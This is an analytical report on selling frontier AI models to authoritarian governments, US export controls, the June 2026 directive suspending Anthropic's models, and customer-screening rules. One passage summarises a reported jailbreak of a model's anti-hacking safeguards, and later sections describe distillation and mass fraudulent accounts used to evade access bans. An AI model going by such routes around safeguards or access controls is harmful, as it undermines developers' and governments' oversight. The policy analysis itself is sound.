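# Whether AI Developers Should Sell Frontier Models to Authoritarian Governments, and How Military Requests Differ

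## What developers sell, and to whom

OpenAI and Google confirmed in July 2026 that they supply AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of the Chinese technology companies Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups*. Anthropic, another leading American developer, refuses to serve Chinese companies or their subsidiaries abroad.

Any Western company that builds leading AI models has to decide whether to sell them to authoritarian governments and the firms those governments control. American law allowed the sales, so each company had to set its own rule. Most of the debate concerns China, and much of the rest concerns the Gulf monarchies, mainly the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, which are American partners with a great deal of money to spend on AI. Opponents of selling fear that the buyer will catch up with the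 democracies, or will use the model to watch and silence its own people. Supporters reply that the buyer can often get a Chinese model instead, and that a company that refuses to sell gives up both revenue and influence. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete for customers, so they are interested parties when they describe their own or each other's policies.

### Frontier models, hosted access and weights

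A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at the time. In late 2026 the newest versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini qualify. Because its capabilities are general, the same model can write software, translate letters, summarise medical records and sort intercepted messages. The seller cannot tell from the product which of these a customer intends to do.

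The group changes every few months, which makes this definition awkward for lawmakers. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of such models, instead counts a model as frontier if its training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computational operations, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. A model can meet one definition but not the other. A developer with an efficient training method could reach the frontier with fewer operations, and a model that passed the threshold two years ago may since have fallen well behind. Capability is the better guide for decisions about a sale, because it is what the buyer pays for.

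A model's weights are the numbers adjusted during training, and anyone who loads them onto suitable computers can run the model. Developers of frontier models mostly keep the weights and sell hosted access, which lets customers use a model that stays in the data centres of the seller or its cloud partner. Customers type requests into an app or have their software send them through a programming interface (API). The seller normally knows which account sent a request. It can check requests against its usage policy and close the account.

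Developers can close accounts quickly. In June 2026 OpenAI suspended API access for users affiliated with Alibaba, according to Il Sole 24 Ore, because it suspected them of distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 12 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days earlier. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, recounts that Anthropic shut off every customer, including Americans, to be sure of complying. A cut-off ends only future use, so users who had already collected a model's answers could still train on them.

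A buyer who holds the weights is in a much stronger position. The buyer can run the model on its own machines for as long as it has them, without the seller's help or knowledge. It can also train the model further, for instance until it stops refusing certain requests. A contract may forbid this and the seller may sue, but the buyer would still have the weights, and a suit against a government in its own courts is a poor remedy. The seller can do little more than withhold the next version. California's lawmakers took the loss of weights seriously. Under the text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), unauthorised copying of a frontier model's weights can count as a "critical safety incident".

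Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, so they cannot refuse a customer or close an account. When OpenAI blocked access from China in July 2024, Chinese programmers turned to open models, at the time mostly from the American company Meta, according to The Star's *China is spending billions to become an AI superpower* (2025). They lost only the difference in capability between OpenAI's models and the best free substitute, apart from the trouble of switching. The added capability of a sale is that same difference, between what a buyer can do with the model and what it could do with the best alternative available to it.

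### Four kinds of buyer

"Selling to the UAE" can mean four quite different sales, and much of the public debate treats them as one.

A government ministry buys for the state's own administration. For example, a health ministry may want summaries of patient records, or an interior ministry may want to search police files. The two contracts may look almost identical, so the seller learns more from what the office using the model does than from which country is buying.

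The second kind is a company that the state can compel, even if the state doesn't own it. A law, a licence, a board seat or a threat may be enough to make the company hand over data, accounts or staff time. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security chief, chairs both G42, an Emirati AI firm, and MGX, an AI investment company that G42 helped to found. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* uses internet address records to argue that both companies have set up their servers so that staff can use Anthropic's tools, including Claude. The records suggest an arrangement for access, but they cannot show how much staff use Claude or for what. MGX also bought shares in Anthropic twice in 2026, so it may be both a customer and a part-owner.

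Whether a given company belongs in this group is often in dispute. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are all on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of firms that Washington accuses of ties to the Chinese military (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*). Alibaba has asked an American court to take it off the list and calls the designation "arbitrary and capricious".

Other potential customers are private companies and citizens living under an authoritarian government, such as a dentist in Riyadh, a student in Shenzhen or an exporter in Dubai. They did not choose their rulers, and a refusal aimed at the state also affects them. But a seller cannot assume that a private customer is out of the state's reach, and the more repressive the country, the harder it is to tell a private firm from one the state can compel. On its 2026 scorecard for the UAE, the American non-profit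 Freedom House gives the country one point out of four for the freedom to own property and run a business without undue interference, and none for an independent judiciary. An exporter in Dubai who receives an official demand for company data has no independent court to turn to.

An armed force or intelligence service may want a model to choose targets, conduct surveillance or break into computers, and secrecy limits what the seller can find out after the sale. Such customers exist in democracies too. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon concerned domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the US government responded by designating the company a "supply chain risk".

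One organisation can be more than one kind of buyer. In 2019 the *New York Times* reported that the Emirati government was spying on people through a messaging app called ToTok. Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, later tied the app to Tahnoun and G42, according to The Intercept. If he is right, a seller that signed with G42 as an ordinary technology company would have had a customer linked to government surveillance.

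### Which governments count as authoritarian

An authoritarian government is one that citizens cannot remove in free elections and that courts and the press cannot effectively check. Sellers have a financial interest in which governments count as authoritarian, so there is good reason to rely on an outside assessment. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) scores each country out of 100 based on events in 2025, with up to four points for each of ten questions on political rights and fifteen on civil liberties. Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives the country 18 points in total. It scores zero for a freely elected head of government, zero for independent media and zero for an independent judiciary, so it meets every part of the definition.

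The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden produces a separate liberal democracy index from the ratings of several thousand scholars and country experts. The index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with the strength of courts, parliaments and civil liberties. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) also sorts countries into types. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the executive. An electoral autocracy holds them, but without enough freedom of speech and association, or enough fairness in the voting, to make them democratic. The table shows V-Dem's results beside the scores in Freedom House's *Countries and Territories*, with the United States for comparison.

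| Country | Freedom House score (0–100) | Freedom House status | V-Dem index (0–1) | V-Dem type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 9 | Not Free | 0.04 | Closed autocracy |
| Saudi Arabia | 9 | Not Free | 0.05 | Closed autocracy |
| UAE | 18 | Not Free | 0.08 | Closed autocracy |
| Singapore | 48 | Partly Free | 0.36 | Electoral autocracy |
| United States | 81 | Free | 0.57 | Electoral democracy |

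The Intercept describes Freedom House as backed by the US State Department, which might make its scores suspect in a dispute about American rivals. Freedom House says private donors pay for the whole report. The objection matters little for the first three countries in the table, because a Swedish institute using its own method also puts them in its lowest category.

Singapore is harder to classify. V-Dem scores it 0.43 on elections and political freedoms, against 0.74 for the United States, but 0.77 on courts, legislative checks and civil liberties, about level with the American 0.75. Its government is hard to vote out but the law does restrain it, so the country meets half of the definition. Singapore also matters more to this trade than its size suggests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both opened applied AI labs there and Tencent has deepened its investment in the country, according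 to Ang (2026), in *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore*. A customer in Singapore may be a Singaporean bank or an arm of a company in Hangzhou, and the seller can't use Singapore's scores to assess the second.

A company also can't simply refuse every country that V-Dem classifies as an autocracy. Nord and colleagues count 92 autocracies, including India, which together are home to 74% of the world's people. In the same report, they moved the United States down from liberal to electoral democracy. The scores identify the clear cases and give some sense of degree, but they don't establish where a company should stop selling.

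### Where the countries stand at the end of 2026

American companies make the strongest models on public sale. China's best are some months behind, although RUSI cautions that the evidence for the usual estimates is open to challenge. Beijing is using industrial policy to close the gap, and Chinese companies are getting better at making their own AI chips. They also release many of their models with open weights, which has won them users abroad. Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, and China's Huawei markets models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, to customers in Africa and Latin America. America's allies mainly buy frontier models rather than make them. Since the June cut-off showed that Washington can take a model away overnight, they have begun to look for substitutes.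 The European Commission has proposed measures for "technological sovereignty", and a group of British companies that includes the arms manufacturer BAE Systems plans a British frontier model. The Gulf states also have their own models, such as the Emirati Falcon and the Saudi ALLaM. An authoritarian buyer turned away by one American company can therefore go elsewhere, though perhaps for a weaker model.

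### What a seller has to decide

A company that receives an order from such a buyer has eight questions to work through. Their sequence matters because a firm "no" to an early question can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. What does the law permit? Export controls, which require a government licence before certain goods, software or technology go to foreign places or persons, may leave the company no choice.
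2. Which buyers should the company refuse, and how can it make the refusal hold? It could go by where the customer is, or adopt an ownership rule, which shuts out customers under the control of a restricted country wherever they operate.
3. Does the case for a democratic lead justify refusing? In a policy paper of May 2026 Anthropic wrote that "democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment". Someone can accept that and still doubt that a particular refusal serves it.
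4. What would the sale do to the lead, the number of months by which the best models of one country or group of countries are ahead of a rival's? Selling a chatbot subscription and handing over the weights may have very different effects.
5. What would the government do with the model, and how much of the responsibility would fall on the seller? The answer depends heavily on the added capability, since a government may already have cameras, informers and a Chinese model.
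6. What speaks for selling? Revenue does, and so may the benefit to ordinary users and the influence that the Gulf agreements are supposed to buy.
7. What form of access should the company offer, and on what conditions? Between an app that the seller can switch off and a copy of the weights lie several arrangements, such as a model that runs in the buyer's country on computers under the seller's control.
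8. What changes when the customer is a military? A company that would refuse the Chinese army still has to decide what it will do for its own country's forces, and for those of an ally like the UAE.

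## What the law permits

In December 2026 an American company can sell hosted access to a frontier model to most foreign customers, including Chinese technology groups, without a licence. The law is much stricter about the chips that run these models. The government had a specific control on copies of model weights for 22 months, but it never enforced the control and removed it in November. Sellers can't treat the freedom to offer hosted access as permanent, because in June the Commerce Department withdrew it for two models with a single letter.

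Most of the relevant rules are in the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover exports from the US, onward shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country. They also cover "deemed exports", in which a foreign national receives controlled technology while in the US. A seller has to check what it is supplying, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it, and the sale has to pass all four checks. The buyer's country may add its own rules, as China does for foreign models offered to its public.

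| Check | Hosted access to a model | Copy of the weights | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thing supplied | Normally not an export | An export, but with no classification of its own since 19 November 2026 | Specifically controlled |
| Destination | Open, except to countries under broad sanctions, such as Iran | Open to most countries, including China and the UAE | Licence needed for China, the Gulf monarchies and many others |
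| Customer | Closed to people and firms under Treasury sanctions | Also needs a licence for firms on Commerce's Entity List | Also needs a licence for any firm with a Chinese parent |
| End use | Restricted for certain weapons and foreign military intelligence | Restricted for the same uses | Also restricted for large-scale computing for Chinese firms |

### How the checks apply to models and chips

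Hosted access mostly falls outside the export regulations at the first check. As the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network is not subject to the regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. It took the same position on software that a company hosts on an American server, provided that foreign users can't download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. A customer who sends Claude a question gets text back, and the model stays where it was. By BIS's reasoning nothing has been exported, so the other three checks usually have nothing to apply to.

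Treasury Department sanctions apply to services as well as goods, so a developer generally can't sell subscriptions in Iran or North Korea, or to anyone on the Treasury's list of blocked persons. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security also restricts what Americans may do to support certain weapons programmes and foreign military intelligence services, even when they export nothing. A developer that knowingly served Chinese military intelligence through an API would be taking a serious legal risk. But the developer may not know who it is serving, because such a customer is unlikely to open an account under its own name.

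Sending someone a copy of the weights is an export in the ordinary sense. Weights no longer have the classification number that controlled products have, so they probably fall into a catch-all class, EAR99. Products in that class can go to most countries without a licence. The seller would still need a licence to export to an embargoed country such as Cuba, or to a company on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations it considers a threat to US security or foreign policy. The regulations do not cover published software and technology, so they do not apply to open-weight models.

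The Entity List restricts sales to the companies it names, and for years an unlisted subsidiary could often buy what its parent could not. In September 2025 BIS adopted an "Affiliates Rule" that extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. It suspended the rule weeks later, after trade talks between Trump and Xi, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025). The suspension ran to 9 November 2026. Unless BIS has extended it, a developer handing over weights must now check who owns the customer as well as whether the customer is listed.

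Chips face all four checks. BIS controls advanced AI chips and the servers containing them by name, and exporters need a licence to send them to countries including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS considers applications to export certain chips to China case by case, where it used to presume that it would refuse them. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), BIS has confirmed in guidance that the licence requirement also applies to a company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the company itself is.

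### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

OpenAI and Google lawfully supplied the Singapore subsidiaries of three companies on the Pentagon's 1260H list, which does not restrict whom American companies may sell to. Section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for 2021 orders the Pentagon to name the "Chinese military companies" that operate in the US. Congress later restricted what the Pentagon may buy from companies on the list. Since June 2026 the department may not sign contracts with them, and from June 2027 it may not buy their products through others.

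If a company is on both the 1260H list and the Entity List, the licence requirement comes from the Entity List and applies only to what counts as an export. For a developer, the 1260H list serves as a warning that part of the US government believes the customer has ties to the Chinese military. A developer that also wants Pentagon contracts has reason to consider that warning.

### The control on model weights, 2025 to 2026

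BIS wrote its only specific control on weights in the last days of the Biden administration. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into tiers for chip exports. It also created classification 4E091, which, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker, covered the weights of closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. Models below the threshold and all open-weight models were exempt, according to another firm, King & Spalding. BIS also claimed authority over weights that foreign companies produced abroad, if those companies used chips made with American technology or equipment.

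An American developer would therefore have needed a licence to sell a copy of its best model to an Emirati company. It would not have needed one to sell that company hosted access, because the control applied to the model's weights and a hosted customer would never have received them.

The AI Diffusion Rule did not last long enough to stop a sale. In May 2025, after protests from industry and American allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took 18 months. In the meantime, companies were unsure which parts of the rule still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). On 19 November 2026, BIS formally rescinded most of the rule and deleted 4E091, the control on model weights, without replacing that control.

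Even if BIS had kept the classification, the rule would have missed many of the models it was meant to cover. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold, so it misses these models too. BIS could have lowered the threshold every year, but the rule would then have started to cover older and weaker models that pose little danger.

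A developer probably does not need a licence to send a frontier model to Abu Dhabi, even though an exporter needs one to send a thousand of the advanced chips the model will run on. This gap may be defensible when developers have their own incentive to guard their weights, as they do in most sales today, because the model is worth far more to them than the sale. That incentive is weaker for a developer that is short of money or is offered a very large Gulf contract.

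### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

Chinese companies that couldn't import the best American chips could still rent them in another country, because BIS did not treat the rental as an export. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announces a new rule meant to close that gap and credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing its text. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.

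Section 744.24 of the regulations now requires a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. More than 20 countries, including China, are under one. A data centre that already has the chips also needs a licence if it changes their use, for instance by taking on a large Chinese tenant. Its owner can't avoid the rule by splitting the work between linked sites, because BIS counts them together.

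"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance. BIS calculates this figure for a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance is roughly 15,800. About 760 H100s reach the threshold.

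That is a small installation by industry standards. Running at 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule's stated purpose is to hinder companies from countries of concern that want "to train advanced SI models" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The threshold is low enough to also cover many who rent chips for less demanding work, such as adapting an existing model or running one for customers.

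Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to such companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster call BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements of this kind contestable. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, so the details may still change.

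The rule does not cover the ordinary purchase of answers from a model. BIS describes it as a rule about access to chips and servers, and it requires a licence for exporting or transferring chips. If Tencent's subsidiary in Singapore rents 1,000 H100s from a data centre there, the supplier of the chips needs a licence because the subsidiary's parent has its headquarters in China. If the subsidiary instead pays OpenAI for answers from GPT, it uses chips without controlling them, and nobody needs a licence under section 744.24. Wiley's lawyers conclude that BIS has narrowed its old position on remote access but not entirely overturned it.

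The rule is somewhat unclear in edge cases because it refers to computing power provided "to or for" a company. If one very large Chinese customer's requests took up more than 760 H100s' worth of a developer's capacity at a data centre in Malaysia, BIS could argue that the data centre was providing computing power for that customer.

The headquarters test also leaves out the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which are not under an American arms embargo, so a company like G42 can rent any number of chips without triggering section 744.24. Its suppliers need a licence to ship chips to the UAE, as they did before. BIS did add licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt, but their suppliers must report the transactions.

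### The June 2026 directive

Until June 2026, a developer could assume from BIS's published opinions that hosted access was outside export law. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that seemed to confirm this light approach. Fortune (2026) reported that the order asked agencies to set up a framework in which developers could voluntarily give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before release. A White House official later said that the order bars any mandatory federal licensing of model releases. Ten days after the signing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

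The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic had held back an earlier Mythos model because of its skill at hacking, and on 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against use for hacking. Amazon then told the government it was concerned that users could get around them. Officials say Anthropic failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

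Anthropic gave a different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It received Lutnick's letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, without details of the security concern. Officials had described the jailbreak only verbally, and it amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which the company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing the problem down, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting its position.

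The licence requirement also covered foreign nationals inside the US, including Anthropic's employees. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

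Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS inform an individual company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. An order under the second provision, called an "is-informed letter", takes effect at once and needs no public consultation.

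Both grounds had problems. Commerce can control only things that count as items under the regulations, and it can require a licence only for an export or a transfer. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and had always held that remote access was not an export. The legal definition of "technology" also depends on a connection to a product, but the letter did not identify any controlled product that someone would need the models to develop, make or use. A rule about military intelligence in a few named countries is also a strange basis for restricting civilians elsewhere, such as an accountant in Canada.

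Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gave some factual support to the government's fear about foreign intelligence services, since these models could find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them. If Congress wanted Commerce to be able to control emerging technologies quickly, limiting that power to technologies that people download would make little sense. But this is an argument about what the law should cover, and BIS itself took the opposite position in its opinions for 17 years.

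Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside, but the episode ended before anyone obtained a ruling. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act sets out for emerging technologies. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law had not required one (S&P Global, 2026).

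The same caution led the White House to ask OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it wrote that such a process should not "become the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad.

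Lutnick eased the controls in stages. On 26 June he allowed approved organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time". On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look proactively for security problems, according to DW. Access returned on 1 July. A week later, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would go on general sale on 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light", but a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, 2026).

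For a company deciding whether to sell to an authoritarian government, the directive's legal merits may matter less than how fast it worked. Anthropic disputed the order but obeyed it the same evening. Few companies would risk criminal penalties to contest the meaning of "export". Lutnick's successors can send similar letters, so any long contract for hosted access abroad now has to allow for the US government interrupting it.

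### What the directive did to allies

The directive targeted military intelligence services in China and Russia, but Anthropic already refused to serve Chinese companies. Most customers who lost access were Americans or people in friendly countries. Some were using the models to defend their networks, and Axios reported that the loss had weakened allies' cyber capabilities.

According to RUSI, Anthropic announced on 2 June that it was widening access to Mythos, partly to make amends with European organisations that felt left out. The government took the models away only ten days later. Shortly afterwards, European leaders met Trump, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and other AI companies at the G7 summit in Evian. They did not discuss the directive, and the European leaders left without any assurance that they would not lose access again.

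American companies had anticipated this worry. In 2025 Microsoft promised European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services in Europe. Such a promise can help when the order comes with months of notice, but if the order took effect the same evening, customers would lose the service before the court ruled.

RUSI expect the directive to push other countries further towards home-grown and open-weight models. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it so far. Several of the projects RUSI mention were under way before the directive. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, in February 2026, and South-East Asia's SEA-LION is older. The June directive gave these projects' supporters a better argument for funding. Showing that it changed what governments and companies chose would require figures on what they bought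 afterwards.

If RUSI are right, requiring a licence for every foreign national treats a hospital in Lyon the same as a Chinese state company and gives the hospital a reason to consider Alibaba's Qwen. A developer's narrower refusal to sell to Chinese state companies would not affect the hospital.

### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would settle the legal question that the June directive raised. It would let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access to anything the export regulations cover, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown read the bill as a sign that Congress believes BIS lacks this power today. That reading is reasonable, although legislators sometimes write a bill to confirm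 a power that an agency already has. BIS could write its November rule without the bill because it put the licence requirement on the chips.

The bill would give BIS the authority to write rules for hosted access, but would not itself forbid any sale. The rules might include a headquarters test like the one for chips. Under such a test, a developer selling to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group might need a licence for the first time.

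No comparable control applies to distillation. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". But distillation is not in itself illegal, and Reuters reported in November that it is restricted mainly by the terms of service of developers like OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer that catches a customer distilling its model can close the account and sue for breach of contract, though closing the account is more useful against a company in China.

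Three further proposals deal with frontier AI as a whole, and none was law on 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator within the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would intervene earliest, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. These proposals address whether a model is safe to release. A model that passed could still go to a ministry in Riyadh or a state company in Shanghai, unless export law or the developer's policy prevented it.

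## Which buyers to refuse, and how to make a refusal hold

American law leaves most sales of hosted access to the developer's discretion, so the developer's terms determine whether Tencent's subsidiary in Singapore can get an account. A developer can judge customers by where they are, who owns them or what they do with the model. Anthropic applies all three tests, while OpenAI and Google rely mainly on location and use.

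### Location, ownership and use

Location is the easiest thing to check. The developer compares a customer's internet address, billing details and phone number with a list of countries it serves. Anthropic's consumer terms require users to comply with such a list. The check stops most people who apply openly from China, whether they work for a ministry in Beijing or in the Shanghai office of a German carmaker. It does not stop a Chinese company from applying through an office in Singapore, and some people inside China manage to hide their location.

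Under an ownership test, the developer finds out who controls a customer and refuses to sell if the controlling party is in a restricted country. This blocks the Singapore office and allows the German carmaker. But the test misses firms that a state can compel without owning them. It also takes more work, because the seller has to trace shareholders through company registers, some of which are closed to the public. The test can't screen private individuals, because they have no owners to trace.

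A use test depends on what the customer asks the model to do. It is the only one of the three that would stop a police force in a democracy from tracking protesters, and it would let a hospital in Abu Dhabi summarise its patient records. Its main weakness is that the developer learns how a customer behaves only after giving it access. Many harmful requests also look ordinary. A request to translate an intercepted letter may be identical to a request to translate a business letter, and the developer can't see how the customer uses the answer.

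### Anthropic's ownership rule

OpenAI and Anthropic already kept their products out of China before September 2025, but Anthropic still allowed Chinese companies to buy through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) ended that permission. Anthropic now refuses organisations whose owners control them from a country it doesn't serve, "regardless of where they operate". These include any that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such countries.

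The word "indirectly" matters because large groups often hold their subsidiaries through other companies. Suppose a company in Hangzhou owns all of a Cayman Islands holding company, which owns 70% of a software firm in Singapore. The software firm has no Chinese company on its shareholder register, but the rule still excludes the firm.

Other structures are harder to judge. If the Hangzhou company owned 60% of the holding company, and the holding company owned 60% of the software firm, multiplying the stakes would give 36%, which is below the threshold. Yet the Hangzhou company could outvote the other owners at both levels. Anthropic's announcement gives no method of calculation, but its general ban on outside control would probably exclude this firm too. A joint venture split exactly in half falls just short of "more than 50%", so whether it is excluded may also depend on that ban. The US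 government's suspended Affiliates Rule would have covered a venture half owned by a listed company, because its threshold was "at least" half.

Anthropic's first reason for the rule is that companies controlled by an authoritarian state may be forced to share data or cooperate with its intelligence services. A subsidiary could therefore use Claude to build products that end up with the Chinese military. Anthropic also fears that such companies will distil its models and compete with American and allied technology firms. The concern about competition is partly commercial, since Anthropic is one of those firms. It also applies more widely than the first reason, because a Chinese company can become a stronger competitor even if the state never asks it to cooperate.

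An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Anthropic took in $1.382 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). If the executive meant about $200 million a year, the loss would have been nearly 4% of revenue at that quarter's pace. That is a sacrifice, but one that a company growing so fast could afford. The executive's estimate was also the company's own forecast, made before anyone knew how many Chinese customers would leave.

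### The Singapore subsidiaries

The sales to Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent that the Financial Times uncovered in July 2026 would have broken Anthropic's rule but were consistent with the sellers' own policies. OpenAI said it blocks direct access from mainland China but lets some Chinese-owned companies use its models in places where it can enforce safeguards and watch for misuse. "We don't think nationality alone should decide access," it added, as quoted in The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026). Google said its services were available in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid distillation. It also argued that geographical limits alone can't stop distillation, because sophisticated actors get around them.

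This approach is defensible. Tencent's accountants in Singapore endanger no one by using GPT to check invoices. A customer that signs a contract in its own name is also easier to monitor than one that hides its identity, and Singapore's courts can enforce the contract.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, disagrees. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, he argues that the most advanced models should be closed to companies headquartered in China, wherever they log in from.

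Both sides can cite the Alibaba case. OpenAI's monitoring led it to suspend Alibaba-affiliated users in June and report the suspected distillation to the US government, but those users had already collected some of the model's answers. OpenAI disclosed the suspension after the Financial Times contacted it about the sales, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*. Once OpenAI suspected misconduct, it treated Alibaba's users as a group, much as Anthropic had done from the start.

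Anthropic's stricter rule doesn't seem to have kept Alibaba out either. In June Anthropic told Congress that it believed Alibaba had created around 25,000 fraudulent accounts and used them for more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude. Alibaba had not commented when Il Sole 24 Ore reported the accusation. If Anthropic is right, its ban turned away a customer that would have signed a contract, and Alibaba used Claude anyway through thousands of accounts Anthropic couldn't identify. But a contract might not have prevented this, since a company can hold one official account and many false ones.

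Much of the disagreement depends on what a developer is worried about. A developer worried about misuse can sell to Tencent and watch for it. But if the worry is that Tencent, which builds its own AI models, will get better at building them, then ordinary help with programming is part of the problem. Monitoring won't flag that help, because Tencent is using the product as intended. Of the three tests, only an ownership rule addresses this second worry.

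OpenAI and Google set out these positions in July. Anthropic has since tightened its enforcement, and a policy effective 12 November again bases eligibility on location and ownership, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026).

### The tests applied to five buyers

The table assumes a developer that serves the UAE but not China, uses Anthropic's 50% threshold and forbids surveillance and distillation.

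| Buyer | Location | Ownership | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry in Beijing | Refuse | Refuse | Depends on the task |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company | Accept | Refuse | Accept and monitor |
| London start-up, 40% owned by a Chinese company | Accept | Accept, unless the Chinese shareholder has control | Accept and monitor |
| Emirati state company in Abu Dhabi | Accept | Accept | Depends on the task |
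| Chinese student in New Zealand | Accept | Does not apply | Accept |

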